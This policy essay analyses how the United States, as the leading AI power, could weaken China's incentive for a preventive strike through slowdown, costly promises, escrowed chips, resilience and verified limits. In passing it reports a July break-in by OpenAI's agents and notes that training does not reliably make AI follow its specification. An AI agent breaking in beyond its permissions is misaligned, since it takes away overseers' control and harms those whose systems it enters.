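Nuclear weapons have not ended preventive attacks on countries without them. Fear of an Iraqi bomb was one of the main justifications for the American invasion of 2003, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. States with overwhelming force still use it to deny weaker rivals a new capability, but they have been far more careful with rivals that could destroy their cities.

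The speed of an AI-driven shift has no good precedent. German leaders talked about 1917 for several years, Hitler gave himself up to eight years, and Japan had fuel for about two. A government facing an intelligence explosion might have only months to decide on an attack and prepare it. Japan's navy spent most of 1941 planning and training for Pearl Harbor, so a government that began preparing only when it recognised the danger might be ready too late.

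## What the leading side can do to weaken the incentive

A government that expects to fall far behind may have only months to decide whether to act, but the leading side can start to influence that decision years earlier. It can change what the rival expects to happen if it waits, how likely an early move is to succeed, what the rival would lose by making it, and how sure the rival is that the lead will become decisive. Most policies affect several of these at once, sometimes weakening the incentive in one way while strengthening it in another.

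| Policy | Rival's prospects if it waits | Rival's prospects if it acts | Cost of acting | Rival's certainty that the lead will be decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the lead quickly | Worse | Worse, once the lead exists | Higher, once the lead exists | Higher |
| Slow down or keep rough parity | Better | Little change | Little change | Lower |
| Promise restraint | Better, if the rival believes it | Little change | Little change | Higher, if the promise reveals new weapons |
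| Protect AI sites and other targets | Little change | Worse | Higher, if the leader can still retaliate | Little change |
| Share benefits or agree on limits | Better | Little change | Higher, since the rival would lose the benefits | Lower, if the limits hold |

### Widening the lead quickly

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic describes two possible outcomes. In the one it prefers, the United States has tightened its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has adopted AI faster than the United States has, and cheap Chinese systems are spreading through poorer countries.

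To secure the first outcome, Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, punish distillation and help American companies sell AI abroad. It also wants to close the gap in the law that lets Chinese companies rent chips in other countries that can't be freely sold to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models this way in Southeast Asia.

Anthropic expects a large lead to help keep the peace. It says overwhelming superiority in AI would deter aggression and give Washington more influence over Beijing, including on AI safety. It also says a close race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments reluctant to regulate them. The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the point about precautions, since a leader that is further ahead can be more careful without losing the race.

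A large lead can deter an attack only once it exists, but the prospect of one can frighten a rival immediately. In the starting case of the earlier calculation, American superiority would have to cut China's chance of winning a war from 0.30 to about 0.21 before waiting became China's better choice. Until then, each sign that the lead was growing would make waiting look worse without making an attack much harder. Anthropic's May 2026 paper gave Beijing about two years' notice of the lead that the company hopes to see in 2028.

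*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) makes this objection to Amodei, arguing that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". It cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

Anthropic's paper denies that the competition has a point after which one side has won. That might reassure Beijing, but the paper also says a lead would let democracies obtain "favorable terms with authoritarian states". In Fearon's model, a declining state fights to avoid such terms.

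### Slowing down

A slower shift in power would give the two sides more time to bargain and China more time to catch up. It would also give Beijing less reason to think a small lead was about to become permanent. American companies have begun to discuss slowing down, though mainly because they fear losing control of AI.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools matter because neither the US nor a rival government could rely on the other's promise to slow down if it could not check that promise.

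Amodei took up the idea in September. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he had thought in January that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he was alarmed by the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He proposes three steps:

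1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

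The plan would keep the American lead. According to Bauschard, Amodei's condition is that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a pause and calls for cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would therefore be cooperating with a country that was still trying to keep it behind.

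Part 2 also proposes a legal "speed limit" on using new models to build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a 60-to-90-day wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed part of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

Critics think this helps China, as Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. How much it helps depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Suppose it would have made research 1.5 times as fast. During a 90-day wait, the company's researchers keep working with the old model and lose the equivalent of 45 days of work at the old speed. They could make that up in 30 days at the new speed, so each wait sets them back about a month. If China did not slow down, three such waits would use up roughly the three-month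 lead that Raschka measured in December. A 14-day wait would set them back less than five days.

The critics are therefore right that a long wait imposed on one side could use up a short lead. But the United States would still have far more compute than China, and losing some of its lead would help make waiting more attractive to Beijing. The 14-day wait is too short to have much of either effect.

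### Choosing which advantages to pursue

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that "leading in AI" could mean many things, from better benchmark scores to better factories, drones or cyber defences. He suggests asking whether an advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside the laboratory and survives countermeasures, and how long it lasts.

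The leading side can use the same questions to decide what to build. The United States could push hard for advantages such as AI that repairs flaws in American software, which protects the country without threatening any other government's survival. It could hold back from advantages such as AI that tracks Chinese submarines and mobile missiles, which threatens the weapons that make it tolerable for China to fall behind.

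Preserving China's ability to do the United States serious harm after the power shift would matter a great deal, because in the bargaining model China would wait if it kept that ability. As a precedent, Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

China could check some of this itself, because interceptors, satellites and undersea sensors are physical objects that take time to build. It could not be sure that the United States would hold back forever, and an intelligence explosion might shorten the warning of a buildup. But China would still have more time to respond than if the equipment were already in place.

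The United States could go further and give China some of the chips it lacks, which would be harder to take back than a promise. In the earlier calculation, a modest rise in China's later chance of winning was enough to make it wait. But the chips could also strengthen censorship and policing in China, and narrow the gap between the two countries' laboratories, which would give both a reason to cut corners on safety. These harms are hard to justify now, when there is little evidence that Beijing expects the American lead to be decisive. Limiting what the United States itself builds would do less harm and be easier to reverse if China took advantage.

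### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest study a different problem, in which the United States gets the advantage and has to persuade others that it won't use that advantage to destroy them. A bare promise is easy to make, so they consider ways to make one costly. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal by when the leader bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Would an aggressive leader copy it? |
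|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would cost it its reputation | Yes, and it would break the pledge later if the gain exceeded the penalty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large research project on making AI follow rules | Yes |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Keeping that project going for years | Yes |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the payment if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, and it would give up the assets if dominance were worth more |

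Sunk and instalment costs fail as signals of restraint because an aggressive United States would pay more than a restrained one. Both would pay to avoid a preventive war, but the aggressive one would also be buying the chance to dominate. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would deter the restrained one too. China can therefore learn little about what Washington will do later from seeing it spend money on a good cause.

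Tying hands works better in principle because the leading country is punished only if it breaks its promise. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Governments usually punish one another in later dealings, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need those dealings. Patell and Guest still expect some penalty, since Americans may prefer prospering alongside other countries to ruling them as tyrants.

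One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but small to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. Another, the type shift problem, is that officials and their aims may change before the promise is tested.

### How large the penalty has to be

In Patell and Guest's model, the United States makes its promise, and China then either attacks or waits. If China waits, the United States gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive American government then keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what the government would gain from dominance.

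Suppose China thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will face an American government that gains nothing from trampling China, a 25 per cent chance of one that values doing so at 50, and a 15 per cent chance of one that values it at 200. China would lose 100 if it were trampled and 20 if it fought a preventive war, which would certainly stop the American project. It therefore waits if it puts the chance of being trampled at 20 per cent or less.

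| Penalty for breaking the promise | Governments that would still break it | Chance that China is trampled | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Those that value dominance at 50 or 200 | 40% | Attack |
| 30 | Those that value dominance at 50 or 200 | 40% | Attack |
| 50 | Only those that value it at 200 | 15% | Wait |
| 200 | None | 0% | Wait |

A penalty of 200 would make the promise fully credible, but a penalty of 50 is enough to keep the peace. A penalty of 30 achieves nothing, so adding small penalties may seem useless until their total is large enough.

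The two problems that Patell and Guest identify could still undo the promise. China attacks if the penalty consists of assets worth 50 today but growth makes them worth only 10 to the United States by the time it could dominate. China also attacks if it thinks a government of either milder kind has a 10 per cent chance of turning into one that values dominance at 200, because the chance of being trampled then rises from 15 to 23.5 per cent.

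Doubt about the lead, by contrast, makes China more willing to wait. If China sees only an even chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, the risk it can accept from American intentions doubles to 40 per cent, and it waits even without a penalty. If an attack would also have only an even chance of stopping the project, the acceptable risk doubles again to 80 per cent.

For this reason, Patell and Guest are more hopeful about restraint in realistic conditions than in the hardest case. The rival's own doubts already reduce its fear, so the promise has to remove only the fear that remains. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise may also need to hold for only a few years.

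### Putting limits into AI, weapons and law

If the United States were unable to break its promise, no penalty for breaking it would be needed. Patell and Guest call measures that make breaking a promise impossible "foreclosure guarantees". The United States could build AI that lacks the abilities needed to overpower other countries, or AI that has them but always refuses to use them that way.

One modest step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's AI should behave. The United States has already accepted this principle in the UN Charter. But training does not reliably make AI follow its specification, and anyone who holds a model's weights can easily remove many of its limits. For this step to reassure China, it would have to know that the model was safe when tested and that nobody had changed it since.

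The limits would also have to cover what the AI invents. A system that refuses to plan an attack might still discover a material or a sensor that makes one possible, and banning all such research would give up much of AI's value. The AI would also have to pass the same limits on to the systems it helped build. Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking in an AI's principles across generations could just as easily lock in bad ones, or prevent its makers from correcting a dangerous mistake. Limits enforced by the chips might take several years to develop.

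They describe three more speculative mechanisms, which they think the United States is very unlikely to accept at present:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. An aggressive United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to defeat the holder and its main target at the same time.
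- **Active shields.** These weapons would fire only in response to an attack. Each side would have a reason to look for ways to fool them, so it might be easier to agree on weapons that switch themselves off inside a rival's territory. They would also have to make up a large part of the American arsenal.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger damage to American assets, for example by cutting power to military data centres. A false alarm, or a trick by an adversary, could cause the same damage.

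The escrow proposal looks the most promising because AI chips might keep their value in a world with advanced AI, whereas a fixed sum of money might not. Unlike a gift of chips to China, it would also let the United States keep using them.

Congress could help a little by passing an ordinary law that requires a president to consult it before any first strike, including a covert one. Such a law would be hard to draft. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack carried out by AI might meet neither condition. In exceptional circumstances, a president can already limit reports on covert action to eight members of Congress. Tighter rules for secret AI weapons might reassure China, but they might also reveal that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

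These measures all address other countries' fear for their survival, which is only one of Beijing's fears. An American promise not to invade or disarm China would not ease the party's fear of foreign ideas and influence. A promise to stop supporting free information abroad would address that fear, but many Americans would rightly refuse to make it.

### Deterring an attack and surviving one

The leading side can also make early action less rewarding, whatever its rival believes. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to "ride out" the transition to AGI rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against its adversaries' new AI-enabled weapons. They take the idea from the Cold War, when making nuclear forces harder to destroy also made the rivalry more stable. Their strategy has the advantage of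 not depending on a correct forecast of when AGI will arrive or what it will do.

Resilience has its largest effect on attacks meant only to cause delay. In the earlier example, a 50% chance of postponing the power shift by five periods was worth about 0.42 to the attacker. If better protection cut that chance to 10%, the attack would be worth about 0.08, and few governments would risk a war for that.

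Michael Mazarr of RAND combines resilience with reassurance in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. His programme has four parts:

1. The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and back the promise with openness and other measures that build confidence.
2. The United States improves its intelligence on foreign AI, so that it can follow a rival's progress and tell who is behind an attack.
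3. It keeps investing in AI and in its use, so that it never falls far behind.
4. It protects its AI sites, its infrastructure and the public against attacks and accidents.

Mazarr considers the last part the most important. Mutual deterrence in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to survive an attack and retaliate. He wants something similar for AI, whereas MAIM would keep both sides constantly ready to strike first.

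His programme depends on his forecast that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, from many small advances in different fields. Neither side would then face a single moment when it had to act or submit. He accepts that leaders may see things differently, and that a sudden threshold could change the situation. His forecast is plausible for factories and armed forces, which change slowly, but less so for AI research, given recent evidence that AI is speeding it up. If he is wrong, the protected sites would still discourage an attack, but the promises would be under much greater strain.

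The United States can start early, while its lead still looks modest, and improve its defences gradually. This would reduce the danger that a rival will attack before the better defences are ready.

### Sharing benefits and agreeing on limits

A rival that gains from the leader's progress has more to lose by attacking the leader. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise uses of AI that benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases. The promise of shared benefits is easier to believe if some arrive before the power shift. Medicines and cheap model access that China already has are worth more to Beijing than the share Aschenbrenner would have the United States offer after it has won.

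A joint limit on AI would address the power shift itself, but each side would need a way to check the other. Patell and Guest's account of verification implies that China would need to know at least the following:

- where the large computing sites in the United States are, so that it could rule out a secret project;
- what those sites are being used for, without learning how to build the most advanced models;
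- whether the models there have dangerous abilities, according to tests that both sides accept;
- whether anyone has changed those models since the tests.

The United States would need the same knowledge about China. Ruling out secret sites requires invasive checks but may be easier than judging an AI's abilities, because large data centres need a lot of power and equipment. Limits on compute may therefore be more practical than limits on what models can do.

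josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, surveys ways to verify a joint slowdown and cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Public opinion of this kind could help the United States make a believable promise. Beijing may doubt that Americans would hold back for China's sake, but it has less reason to doubt that they would hold back for their own.

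By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to any limits. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two match closely, except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence". President Trump uses this term for AI in general, so it does not show that the talks were about superintelligence in the usual sense. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the two countries would speed up work on military crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

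On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the next round of talks to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports this and notes that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue contained no commitment to slow down. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The "joint guardrails" Trump announced after the APEC summit have not yet made the arrangement much clearer.

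The channel could still prevent some wars. If an American data centre failed without explanation, officials could ask Beijing about it before treating the failure as sabotage. Shared testing methods could also become the basis for later inspections. But neither measure limits what the United States could do with a decisive lead, so neither solves the commitment problem.

### Policies that undermine each other

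Some of these policies could cancel each other out. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry, but also offering China more openness. Hidden sites are harder to attack, but they would make it much harder for the United States to prove that it had no secret project. It could avoid most of this problem by declaring where its large sites are and protecting them with stronger buildings, backup power and air defences.

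Mazarr's promise not to attack China's AI would also conflict with Stokes's proposal to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centres. A government can keep such plans secret, but if they leak, its public assurances will look like a trick. Chip controls also conflict with Amodei's call for cooperation, but the two could be compatible if Washington said which controls it would relax in return for verified limits, and then relaxed them as promised.

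Openness can also alarm a government that was not yet frightened, so the United States would do better to agree on limits and inspections before it has anything alarming to show.

### Judging a policy by what the rival can check

Beijing needs assurances it can check, preferably ones that would still bind an American government with worse aims. It can't see American intentions, and it has to consider what a future president might want. A common error in this debate is to judge a policy by the leading side's intentions anyway. Americans who have no wish to conquer China may regard a growing lead as obviously defensive, or a promise of restraint as obviously sincere.

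A useful test of a policy is whether a government that planned to dominate its rivals could adopt it and lose nothing. Such a government would readily give speeches about sovereignty, set up an incident channel and share the benefits of medical research. It could also accept a 14-day wait, especially if the company concerned could redact the evaluators' reports, as Anthropic did with METR's. It would be much less willing to leave China's nuclear deterrent intact or to keep a large share of its chips in a country that could destroy them.
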